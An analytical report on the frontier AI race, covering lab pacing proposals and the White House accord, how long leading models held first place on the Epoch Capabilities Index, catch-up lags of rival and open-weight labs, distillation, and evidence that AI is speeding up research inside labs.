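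Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "We can't pause", on the grounds that China wouldn't (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*). President Trump also rejected a slowdown (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). On September 29, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an external auditor and have an independent board committee oversee the results.

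The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and doesn't limit speed. Gan therefore expects the race to stay as fast as before, though the accord could make it safer. If the audits led every lab to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe in the model would fall from 75% to 54%. The labs would also race harder, raising their research share from 50% to 75%, which would cancel part of the benefit. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4%.

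Amodei's second essay, on November 30, went further. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the law the essay outlines would apply only to frontier companies, which couldn't use a much more capable model to help build the next frontier models for an initial 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt. Amodei argued that self-regulation isn't enough because one company that ignored the rules could endanger everyone.

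Unlike the accord, this would directly affect how fast labs develop and bind every American frontier lab. The mildest common rule in Gan's table, which delays the end of the period by at most 12 months, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%. Four 90-day waits would add about a year if progress stopped during each one, but labs could keep making progress with older models, so the effect would probably be smaller.

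The effect would depend largely on which models had to wait. Anthropic already applies a 14-day wait to its own new models if they advance the frontier, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Suppose a law required a 90-day wait only for models that advance the frontier, counting unreleased models as part of that frontier. A follower that matched the leader's new model two months later could use its own model for research immediately, a month before the leader could use its model. This would greatly reduce the benefit of being first, and therefore of racing. If every lab instead had to wait after every large improvement, the order of the labs and the gaps between them would stay about the same.

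Critics object that such rules would protect the companies that propose them. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video startup, argued that incumbents can write rules that only large labs can afford to follow, which shuts others out, Freedom Bunker reported. Others doubt that the labs sincerely support the rules. The New York legislator Alex Bores pointed out in Axios that OpenAI had worked to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several states. By contrast, Representative Greg Casar called for a ban on AI too powerful to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

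The models can't settle the dispute about incumbents. In Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, labs earn more when they all pace, so a lab might ask for common rules out of fear, self-interest or both. In Gan's model, having fewer labs also reduces the danger, so keeping newcomers out looks beneficial. But that model has no prices, so it can't show what customers would lose. Gan suggests treating agreements about research speed and safety differently from agreements about prices or output. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

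### Slowing down with one leader or several

A lab with no serious rivals would find it easiest to slow down. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a team with a large enough lead takes full precautions. In Gan's model, a lab on its own has no contest to win and no rivals whose losses it could ignore, so it chooses the pace a common rule would set without needing the rule. It would still ignore harm to everyone outside the company, and if it misjudged the danger, nobody could easily make it slow down.

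A leader with followers can pause only for as long as they need to catch up, which may be a short time even if its lead in capability is huge. The pause could last somewhat longer if the followers had relied on copying the leader, since they would have less and less to copy.

When several labs are close, a lab that slows down alone loses more and achieves less. Freedom Bunker reported that Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei called "very substantial" because American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is more than half of the 2.4-month lead that OpenAI and Anthropic had over Google in late October, and nearly as long as the seven weeks the median model spends at the top. Close competitors therefore need a common rule, or some way to see each other's progress and respond.

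Whether close competitors race depends on how much a lab gains by being slightly ahead. If customers switch models within weeks and the second-best lab still earns billions, a short lead isn't worth much. In Gan's model, making the contest half as decisive cuts the labs' research share from 50% to 8%, lengthens the period from 18 to 29 months and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. The most dangerous situation is a close race in which labs believe a small lead at the right moment will decide the outcome, as it might if AI research became fully automated.

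A mandatory wait could also bring some releases forward. A single leader keeps its best model back mainly to use it for research, and it would lose that benefit during the 60 to 90 days of the wait. It would therefore give up less by selling the model during that time, unless regulators blocked the release or the lab feared that rivals would copy the model. Labs in a close race already have strong reasons to sell a new model quickly, so the wait would probably change their release dates less.

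## How long leads have lasted since 2023

OpenAI's GPT-4 was the highest-rated model for 352 days, from its release on March 14, 2023 until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on February 29, 2024. Epoch AI counted 17 leading models after GPT-4, through June 2026, and found that the median one led for about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the longest of these later leads at 98 days, less than a third as long as GPT-4's. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 84 and OpenAI's GPT-5 for 61.

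The method is simple. A model becomes the leader if it scores higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index than every model released before it, and its lead ends when the next such model comes out. The count starts with GPT-4 because older models have too few benchmark results for reliable scores. (Epoch AI's published scores give 16 later leaders instead of 17 if each launch day can have only one. The median is still about seven weeks.)

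GPT-4 started with a much larger lead than any later leader. In the scores Epoch AI retrieved on September 1, 2026, it was 16 points above Meta's LLaMA-65B, the best earlier model from another lab. Just before Claude 3 Opus came out, the closest rival was still 5 points behind. These early scores are rough, and GPT-4's 90% interval runs from 121 to 130.

The frontier also moved more slowly before reasoning models, rising by about 6 points a year, compared with about 14 a year since the first ones came out in September 2024. A five-point lead would last ten months at the old pace and just over four at the new one. Leads would therefore have become shorter even if rivals had stayed as many points behind as they were in 2023.

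### Models change faster than labs

A model typically stays on top for seven weeks, but a lab's lead can last longer because OpenAI has often replaced its own leading model. In the September data, the leading model changed 17 times between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5. OpenAI overtook itself eight times, and the lead passed to another lab nine times.

The table lists every leader since September 2024. The last two columns give each leader's margin, in index points, over the best model from any other lab, first on the day it took the lead and then just before losing it. Both margins are calculated from the September scores.

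| Model | Lab | Took the lead | Days on top | Margin at first | Margin at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | OpenAI | Sept. 12, 2024 | 96 | 6.6 | 1.5 |
| o1 | OpenAI | Dec. 17, 2024 | 98 | 7.5 | 0.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | March 25, 2025 | 22 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| o3 | OpenAI | April 16, 2025 | 55 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| o3-pro | OpenAI | June 10, 2025 | 58 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | Aug. 7, 2025 | 61 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
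| GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | Oct. 7, 2025 | 42 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | Nov. 18, 2025 | 23 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | Dec. 11, 2025 | 56 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI | Feb. 5, 2026 | 28 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | March 5, 2026 | 49 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | April 23, 2026 | 47 | 5.8 | 4.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | June 9, 2026 | 84 by Sept. 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 on Sept. 1 |

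From September 12, 2024 to June 9, 2026, OpenAI had the top model on 590 of 635 days (93%). Google had it for the other 45 days, in two spells of about three weeks each. Anthropic had led twice earlier in 2024, for 40 and 84 days. OpenAI's leads since GPT-4 lasted 72, 194, 216 and 180 days, so they typically lasted about six months.

This is unlikely to be luck. OpenAI made ten of the 12 leading models in those 21 months. If three labs were equally likely to produce each new leader, one of them would make at least ten of the 12 only about once in 600 tries. The true probability is somewhat higher because the releases weren't independent. GPT-5 Pro, for instance, was a stronger version of a model that was already in the lead.

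The choice of release date also changes how long a lead lasted. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Epoch AI's study uses the experimental version from March 25, 2025, while its September list uses a preview from March 31. With the later date, o1 would have led for 104 days and Gemini for only 16. The index covers only released models. OpenAI had announced o3 in December 2024, four months before releasing it, so during Google's first lead OpenAI already had a model that would score higher.

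### How much of OpenAI's lead was real

Epoch AI's study has no significance threshold. Any increase in the estimated score counts as a change of leader, even if it is a fraction of a point. Most of the changes in the table are small in this sense. From Gemini 2.5 Pro on, every new leader's 90% interval overlaps with the interval of the leader before it. (GPT-5 has no interval because its score is fixed at 150, but that score is inside o3-pro's interval.)

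It would be easy to conclude that OpenAI was never clearly ahead, but that isn't right either. Many of those small steps were from one OpenAI model to the next, and the gap to other labs was often larger. OpenAI's best model was above the whole 90% interval of its nearest rival, with no overlap, on 219 of the 635 days:

- for 12 days after o1-mini came out
- for ten weeks after o1, until Claude 3.7 Sonnet
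- for 15 weeks after GPT-5, until Gemini 3 Pro
- for five weeks after GPT-5.5 Pro, until Claude Opus 4.8

For the other two-thirds of the period, either Google led or the top labs were too close to separate with confidence. This test is somewhat conservative, since two models can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap a little.

The seven-week median depends heavily on small differences between models. If a new leader counts only when its interval lies entirely above that of the last leader counted, only six models qualify after GPT-4: o1-mini, o1, o3, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro. Their median completed lead is 107 days, about three and a half months, and GPT-4's own lead grows to 18 months. Google gains the most from this rule, because no model clearly beat Gemini 3 Pro until March 2026. Epoch AI expects that a significance test would lengthen several leads "moderately",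 but the rule used here is stricter than a normal test. The typical meaningful lead therefore probably lasts between seven weeks and three and a half months.

Much of OpenAI's margin comes from its Pro versions, which use more computing power on each answer and cost more. Without them, OpenAI still leads on the same days, but its lead over Gemini 3 Pro in December 2025 falls from 2.0 points to 0.3, and its lead in April 2026 falls from 5.8 to 2.7. Anthropic's lead in June rises from 0.8 points to 3.8. Whether to include the Pro versions depends on the question. They show what a lab can build, but most customers were choosing between the standard versions, where the race was closer.

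Over the 21 months, OpenAI's best model was an average of 2.6 points ahead of the best model from any other lab, counting periods when Google led as negative. At 14 points a year, that is a little over two months of progress. The lead barely changed, averaging 2.6 points before GPT-5 and 2.7 points after it.

Neither simple model fits this well. If having a lead made it easier to extend that lead, OpenAI's should have grown over 21 months in which AI did more and more of the labs' programming, and Google shouldn't have been able to take first place twice. If several equal labs were taking turns in the lead, one of them shouldn't have held it 93% of the time. The pattern looks more like the version of the two-rate model in which one lab has some lasting advantage, such as more chips, and the gap returns to a small constant size after each breakthrough. The scores alone can't show what the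 advantage was, or why rivals closed most of the gap but not all of it.

### A change of leader that depends on the refit

The most important recent change of leader is also one of the least certain. In mid-June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken first place with 161 points to GPT-5.5 Pro's 160, and that no Anthropic model had led since Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The data behind Epoch AI's study of leads, also from June, instead puts GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3 points. By September, Fable 5 was ahead again, by 0.8 points.

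Epoch AI had refitted the index with new results, though neither model had changed. The resulting shifts hardly matter for most purposes, but they can change which lab counts as the leader. If GPT-5.5 Pro had kept its 0.3-point advantage, its lead would have reached 131 days by September 1, the longest since GPT-4, and OpenAI would have led continuously since December 2025. With a shift of about one point, GPT-5.5 Pro instead led for 47 days, and Anthropic then led for nearly three months.

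Google lost a lead in the same way. In the data for a May 2026 study, Epoch AI scored Gemini 3.1 Pro at 156.6 points, enough to lead from February 19 to March 5. Its score fell to 155.1 in the June refit and 154.6 in the September one, both below GPT-5.3-Codex, so OpenAI is now counted as the leader for those two weeks. GPT-5.3-Codex's lead was nearly as uncertain, since Claude Opus 4.6 came out on the same day and was only 0.3 points lower in the June data.

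According to Aigazine, Epoch AI also changed its method in March 2026, from scoring different settings of a model separately to using each model's best result across all of them. All of the leads described here are therefore retrospective, and someone following the index at the time would have seen a somewhat different sequence.

The index was refit more than once in the fall. GPT-6 Astra set a record on it at launch in September, as MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks* noted, and took the lead from Anthropic. By October 23, new data had raised its score by three points, a rise that does not show progress. By late October, OpenAI and Anthropic were tied at 169, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon was within three points.

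A score of 169 is close to the trend Epoch AI fitted to leading models up to June 2026, which gives 167 for late October, with a 90% range from 164 to 173. The public frontier may have sped up slightly by then, but a score in the middle of that range isn't evidence that it did.

Since then, the top positions have also changed quickly on the other main index, from Artificial Analysis. Claude Fable 5.2 replaced Gemini 4 Carbon in first place, and Artificial Analysis (2026) then ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second. On November 18, the firm described Google's next model, Gemini 4 Neon, as a small improvement on Carbon at about 17% lower cost per task. Three labs have therefore held first place on one index or the other since June. The second half of 2026 fits the multi-lab view better than the previous 21 months do, although six months is only about as long as OpenAI usually stays in first place.

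### How far behind the other labs have been

A lab's lag can be measured as the time since another lab's model first beat its best one. This lag grows until the lab releases a better model, so it is longest just before a release and shortest just after. The table gives both extremes for January 2025 to August 2026, calculated from the September scores.

| Lab | Shortest lag | Longest lag |
|---|---|---|
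| OpenAI | None | 3 months (August 2026) |
| Anthropic | None | 7 months (November 2025) |
| Google DeepMind | None | 8 months (August 2026) |
| DeepSeek | 1 month (January 2025) | 12 months (April 2026) |
| xAI | 3 months (July 2025) | 10 months (February 2026) |
| Alibaba | 3 months (July 2025) | 10 months (February 2026) |
| Moonshot | 4 months (July 2026) | 11 months (November 2025) |
| Meta | 5 months (April 2026) | 19 months (April 2026) |

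Meta appears twice in the same month because its release of Muse Spark on April 8, 2026, cut its lag from 19 months to 5. DeepSeek was about a month behind the frontier when it released R1 in January 2025, but a year behind by the spring of 2026. A lab's lag has been a poor predictor of where it would be a year later.

Anthropic was seven months behind in November 2025 but had the lead in June 2026. Google's eight-month lag in August 2026 overstates how far behind it was, because most of its releases that spring and summer were smaller Flash models. After Argon came out in October, Google's lag was between two and three months.

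No lab outside the top three led during this period. xAI and DeepSeek each came close once and then fell back. So the group of labs that can take the lead has been smaller and more stable than the group within a year of the leader.

### Open-weight and Chinese models

Open-weight models have stayed several months behind the frontier, though the exact lag depends on how strict the comparison is. In a May 2026 study, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, and found the last date on which the frontier was not significantly better than that model. The lag averaged four months. An earlier version of the study, from October 2025, found a lag of three months for the period since January 2023.

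"Not significantly better" is a generous standard, because the open model only has to beat the older closed model in 5% of the simulated versions of the index. If the open model must have the higher score outright, the average lag is six months. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At 14 points a year, that is closer to seven months than to four. Six months is therefore probably the better figure to compare with the lags in the table above, which also use plain scores.

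Even this estimate of the lead may be too short. Training aimed at public benchmarks may make open-weight models look more capable than they are, and Epoch AI adds that the leading closed labs don't always release their best models.

Chinese models are a similar distance behind. The best one available trailed the frontier by an average of 6.3 months between January and August 2026, calculated as in the table. The lag was longest in late January, at nine months, and shortest on July 16, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 cut it to just over four. Epoch AI's average for 2023 to early 2026 was seven months. The difference is too small to show that the gap is closing, but it hasn't widened, even though American labs were improving faster in 2026 than in 2023.

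### Does the index underrate Claude?

Some people who follow the index think it is unfair to Anthropic because it reduces everything a model can do to one number. Epoch AI looked for patterns in benchmark scores and found that the main one was general capability, meaning that models good at one test tend to be good at the others. A second pattern separated Claude models from the rest so consistently that it became known as "Claudiness". An index that records only general capability gives a lab no credit for being unusually strong in another way.

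GPT-6 Astra had an early lead over Fable 5.1 on the index, even though Fable was better at software engineering. This weakens the claim that OpenAI led for 93% of the time, though it doesn't make the index wrong, since no single ranking suits every user. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic ahead in the agents era, which began in 2025, and an index with more agent tasks might well have shown Anthropic taking the lead before June 2026.

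Fable 5 is also unusually hard to score because its safeguards hand some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that this happened on about 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis' index, mostly science questions. Artificial Analysis counted the older model's answers, so its score blends two models. Vals AI, another evaluator, published scores both with and without those answers. A blended score fairly describes what customers get but probably understates what Anthropic can build.

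Results can depend even more on the software around a model. MindStudio notes that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark through the standard interface and 99.9% with a different setup. An index that takes each model's best result tends to favor labs whose models people have tested in many ways.

A comparison with Artificial Analysis' index gives some idea of how much these choices matter. The table shows four models that both organizations had rated by September 1, 2026. The two scales differ, so only the order and relative gaps can be compared.

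| Model | Lab | Artificial Analysis | Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 63 | 161.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 62 | 162.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 61 | 161.1 |
| Grok 4.6 | xAI | 61 | 156.2 |

Both put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI, but by a margin small enough to call a tie. Artificial Analysis had also tested Fable 5.1 before its release and gave it 66 points, the highest score it had given up to then. This suggests that Epoch AI's index wasn't underrating Claude by much in September, at least compared with its main competitor.

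The two disagree far more about xAI. Artificial Analysis rates Grok 4.6 level with GPT-5.6 Sol, while Epoch AI rates it 5 points lower, or about four months of progress. Estimated lags for labs outside the top three are therefore very uncertain, and a difference of a month or two between them means very little.

The gaps are easier to interpret as differences in METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model can complete half the time. When the Epoch Capabilities Index launched, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. If that still holds, OpenAI's average lead of 2.6 points meant that its best model could handle tasks about 45% longer than its closest rival's could. Fable 5's 0.8-point lead over GPT-5.5 Pro would mean tasks about 11% longer, a difference few customers would notice. The 8-point gap between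 open-weight and closed models would mean a threefold difference in task length.

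## Do leads grow by themselves, or do rivals copy them away?

OpenAI's lead over the best rival lab averaged about 2.6 points both before and after GPT-5. Either AI-assisted research and copying both had little effect on that lead, or they had strong effects that roughly cancelled out. The spread of reasoning models best shows how fast labs can copy an advance, because this one had a clear starting date and every major lab adopted it.

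### How reasoning models spread

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on September 12, 2024. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for right answers to practice problems, which made it much better at mathematics and science. Four rivals released their own reasoning models within six months.

| Lab | Reasoning model | Release | Months after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
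| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (experimental) | Dec. 19, 2024 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek | R1 | Jan. 20, 2025 | 4.3 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | Feb. 17, 2025 | 5.2 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb. 24, 2025 | 5.4 |

DeepSeek had also shown a preview of its model in November, only ten weeks after OpenAI's.

The method probably spread so quickly because it didn't require a new base model, the raw text predictor that a lab builds first and then refines. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese report on data that Anthropic published in December 2026, the base models of GPT-4o and o1 predict text about equally well. But on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5. A rival with a base model as good as GPT-4o's could hope to get much of that gain from reinforcement learning alone. Anthropic seems to have done this with Claude 3.7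 Sonnet, which scored 140, compared with 133 for its predecessor, although its base model was hardly better. This narrowed Anthropic's gap with o1 from 9.5 points to 2.5, less than three months after OpenAI released the full o1.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the usual unit of computing work), a tenth of its estimate for o1. The o1 estimate is speculative and assumes that GPT-4o was the base model. Neither estimate includes the experiments before the final training run.

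The release dates are a poor guide to how long the copying took. Epoch AI heard by word of mouth that Anthropic had rebuilt the method within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. If so, Anthropic spent most of the 5.4 months before Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release turning a working method into a product. But OpenAI had presumably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so its real head start was longer than the table shows. Some of the apparent copying was parallel research.

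### Later advances

Coding agents, which write and run software with little supervision, are a later case. Anthropic released Claude Code to everyone in May 2025, and Cloutier and colleagues date the start of the agents era to Claude Opus 4.5 that November. They used test suites to measure how long open-weight models took to match the closed models that opened each era. The last column below converts that time into frontier progress, using the Epoch index's trends of 6 points a year before reasoning models and 14 a year afterwards.

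| Closed model | Open-weight model that matched it | Months | Frontier progress in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | 17 | 8 points |
| o1-preview | DeepSeek R1-0528 | 8.5 | 10 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 | 6 points |
| GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | 6 | 7 points |

Catch-up times have fallen a lot, but the capability gap between leaders and rivals has shrunk much less. Rivals matched reasoning models in half the time they took to match GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the frontier advanced at least as far during that shorter period. In the agents era, rivals look closer in both time and capability.

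It is less clear that followers copied what customers were paying for. GPT-5.2 beat Opus 4.5 on the agent tests, but Cloutier and colleagues judged Anthropic's product better because the software around the model was better. In August 2026 they still preferred Claude Fable 5 for their own daily work, although Moonshot's Kimi K3 may score higher on the same tests. Anthropic had added more than $65 billion in annualized revenue since Claude Code's general release, so a rival can match a benchmark score within months without gaining most of the revenue.

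Hacking skill has spread at a similar speed. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model in cybersecurity, matched the level that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

### How advances leave a lab

Some advances spread because labs publish them. DeepSeek described a way to reduce the memory that models need and a form of reinforcement learning that takes less compute, and anyone could use both, including OpenAI and Google. Epoch AI argues that copying in general helps a follower catch up only if the follower gains more from it than the leader does, and that the big labs also read the literature.

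Published methods may also leave out the most valuable part. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of public training recipes and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The models were trained with at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, millions of times less than a frontier model, so the ratio might not hold at scale. If it does, a lab could publish its model design and retain most of its advantage by keeping its data private.

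Researchers who change labs take unpublished knowledge with them. Some have left OpenAI for poorer companies such as Mistral, but others move to the rich labs, which can outbid everyone else. Epoch AI estimates that a junior research scientist earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

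Meta recruited heavily from other labs in 2025, which makes it a good test of how much hiring can do. In an essay dated April 7, 2026, Epoch AI wrote that the results of this hiring remained to be seen. Meta released Muse Spark the next day and cut its lag from 19 months to five. But Meta also had far more chips than most followers, so it's hard to say how much of the improvement came from the new staff. By August it was six months behind, which suggests that hiring can return a lab to the following group more easily than it can put it in the lead.

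Outsiders can also reconstruct an advance from hints. When Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, it revealed only the outline of the design. Within seven months, a small academic team had built a similar model, RoseTTAFold. It was less accurate, scoring 80.3% on a standard measure where AlphaFold 2 had scored 90.2%, but the team probably used about half the computing power.

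A follower that learned every detail of a new model on release day still wouldn't close the gap at once, because training its own model might take three months and the leader would keep working in the meantime. Followers don't seem to know nearly that much, either. Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Z.ai use much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if they could simply copy what other labs had learned.

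### Distillation

A follower can also collect answers from the leader's model and train its own model on them. People usually call this distillation, though the term originally meant training a small model on all the probabilities that a larger one assigns to possible answers.

DeepSeek demonstrated this publicly in January 2025 by training several of Alibaba's Qwen models on about 800,000 examples produced with R1, or roughly 4 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The table gives Epoch AI's summary of the results on two mathematics tests, AIME and MATH, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The size listed for R1 counts only the parameters it uses for each token.

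| Model | Size (billions of parameters) | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model kept most of R1's score on MATH but very little of R1's lead over the 25% that guessing gets on GPQA. Distillation therefore seems to transfer a practiced skill much better than broad knowledge. The table shows how close the distilled models came to R1, but not how much they improved, because it has no scores for the Qwen models before distillation.

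Epoch AI thinks distillation could let a lab use several times less computing power to match a model on a broad set of tests. The evidence for this is patchy. Olmo 3, an open model, beat others of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training. OpenAI's small models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time.

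In 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. MiniMax alone allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. If each averaged 10,000 tokens, that would be 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used in its demonstration. Distillation on this scale could have mattered, but an estimate of the data collected isn't evidence of how much a particular model improved.

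Some researchers look for distillation by comparing the words and phrases that different models overuse. The results of one such analysis could mean that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's. Epoch AI isn't sure how much weight to give this, and has also heard suggestions that Anthropic's models learned from DeepSeek data. Text from many models is now widespread online, so models could resemble each other without any lab intending to copy.

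Distillation has limits, too. A model usually needs its own reinforcement learning to get good at long tasks, so a follower still has to build the practice environments and pay for the training runs. Distillation also works only on models that the follower can use.

### What a tenfold shortage of computing power costs

Epoch AI concludes that all of these channels together probably can't make up for having a tenth of the leader's computing power. A lab with less computing power is unlikely to invent new methods faster, because testing ideas takes a lot of it and some inventions, including the transformer, save more of it at larger scale. Copying methods helps both sides. Distillation favors the lab that is behind, but it probably closes only part of a tenfold gap.

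The essay acknowledges that some of this evidence is weak. Little data is available on labs' total computing budgets, so parts of the argument rely on the power used in training runs. A breakthrough as large as reasoning could change the answer. Chinese labs might also get more chips by renting, smuggling or making them, although Epoch AI thinks the gap with American labs is unlikely to narrow much within two or three years.

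In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. By the third quarter of 2026, its spending had reached almost $40 billion a year, according to Epoch AI. If Anthropic and OpenAI each keep increasing their spending at their current rates, Anthropic will overtake OpenAI in 2027. Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, which it also supplies to other companies. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter, with as much computing power as 2 million Nvidia H100s.

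But a tenfold shortage has so far left followers less far behind than these sums might suggest. At growth of three to four times a year, a lab with a tenth of the leader's budget is spending what the leader spent 20 to 25 months ago, yet the best Chinese models have trailed the frontier by only about six months. Training aimed at benchmarks may make that gap look smaller than it is, and the best Chinese labs may have more computing power than MiniMax or Z.ai. Still, copying and efficiency together seem to close most of the gap, even if they can't put a follower ahead.

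Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. He credits better algorithms for much of the recent progress. If he is right, more labs than expected could afford the final training run for a frontier model, but not the research needed to find the method. That gives rivals more reason to copy the method and the lab that found it more reason to hide it.

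The evidence supports a position between the single-leader and multi-lab views, in which a few labs with huge budgets stay close to each other and the rest follow at a distance that could grow. The claim about the leading labs fits the record well, although money isn't enough to join them, since xAI and Meta both have a great many chips and were about six months behind in August. The claim that the distance could grow is more of a forecast. Chinese and open-weight models have lagged by a fairly steady number of months, and the gap in points will widen only if the frontier speeds up while that lag stays the same.

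Revenue hasn't yet helped any one of the leading labs pull ahead of the others. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimates that OpenAI's revenue has grown three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. OpenAI had the top model for nearly all of that time, so revenue, which funds more chips, grew faster at the lab that was behind.

### How much AI speeds up research inside a lab

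METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most direct evidence of compounding at a frontier lab. METR staff spent eleven weeks there and held about fifteen interviews. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speedup.

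The estimate depends on the method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reported a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different analyses, and only 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested two explanations for the lower figure other than Anthropic pulling away from other developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

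Anthropic's staff reported a much larger effect. Those using its best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If they were really 12 times as productive but the company was moving only twice as fast, something else must have been holding research back, perhaps a shortage of computing power for experiments. The estimate may also be wrong, because people are bad at judging how long their work would have taken without help.

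Code output is easier to count but just as hard to interpret. According to METR's *Notes*, Anthropic said its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that under standard economic assumptions this means coding agents have more than doubled what individual researchers get done. If other work took up half of a researcher's time and had to keep pace with the code, even instant coding could only double the amount of code. An eightfold increase therefore suggests that the other work isn't such a strict bottleneck. Others at METR disagree with Kwa. One reader objected that making code easier to produce lets a team test more ideas without making a larger share of them good, and that some of the extra ideas may not have been worth testing.

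AI agents have looked less impressive as researchers in tests outside the labs. METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to speed up the training of a small language model, which volunteers had already made about 33 times faster. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reported that the two best, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, gained about 1% and 1.5%. People had needed roughly $2,500 worth of work for each 1%. By October, Anthropic's staff were using newer models, and were mostly working alongside them instead of letting them work alone.

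Naam makes a broader case for doubt in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Internal data from OpenAI and Google suggest that models can handle much shorter tasks in real research than benchmarks imply, and Naam finds that the gap has been growing. If so, a doubling in the pace of benchmark progress could overstate how much faster the labs' useful capabilities are improving. But Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, had recently been doubling about every month. The researchers presumably find the agents useful, although the figure doesn't measure how much they help.

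According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw no bottleneck that would clearly stop Anthropic's acceleration in the next 12 months. But METR wasn't confident, because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it got more data.

### What the pretraining-loss record adds

OpenAI's pretraining losses provide evidence that doesn't depend on benchmarks or staff surveys. Pretraining loss measures how well a base model predicts text it hasn't seen, and lower is better. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives losses on the company's own code of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics.

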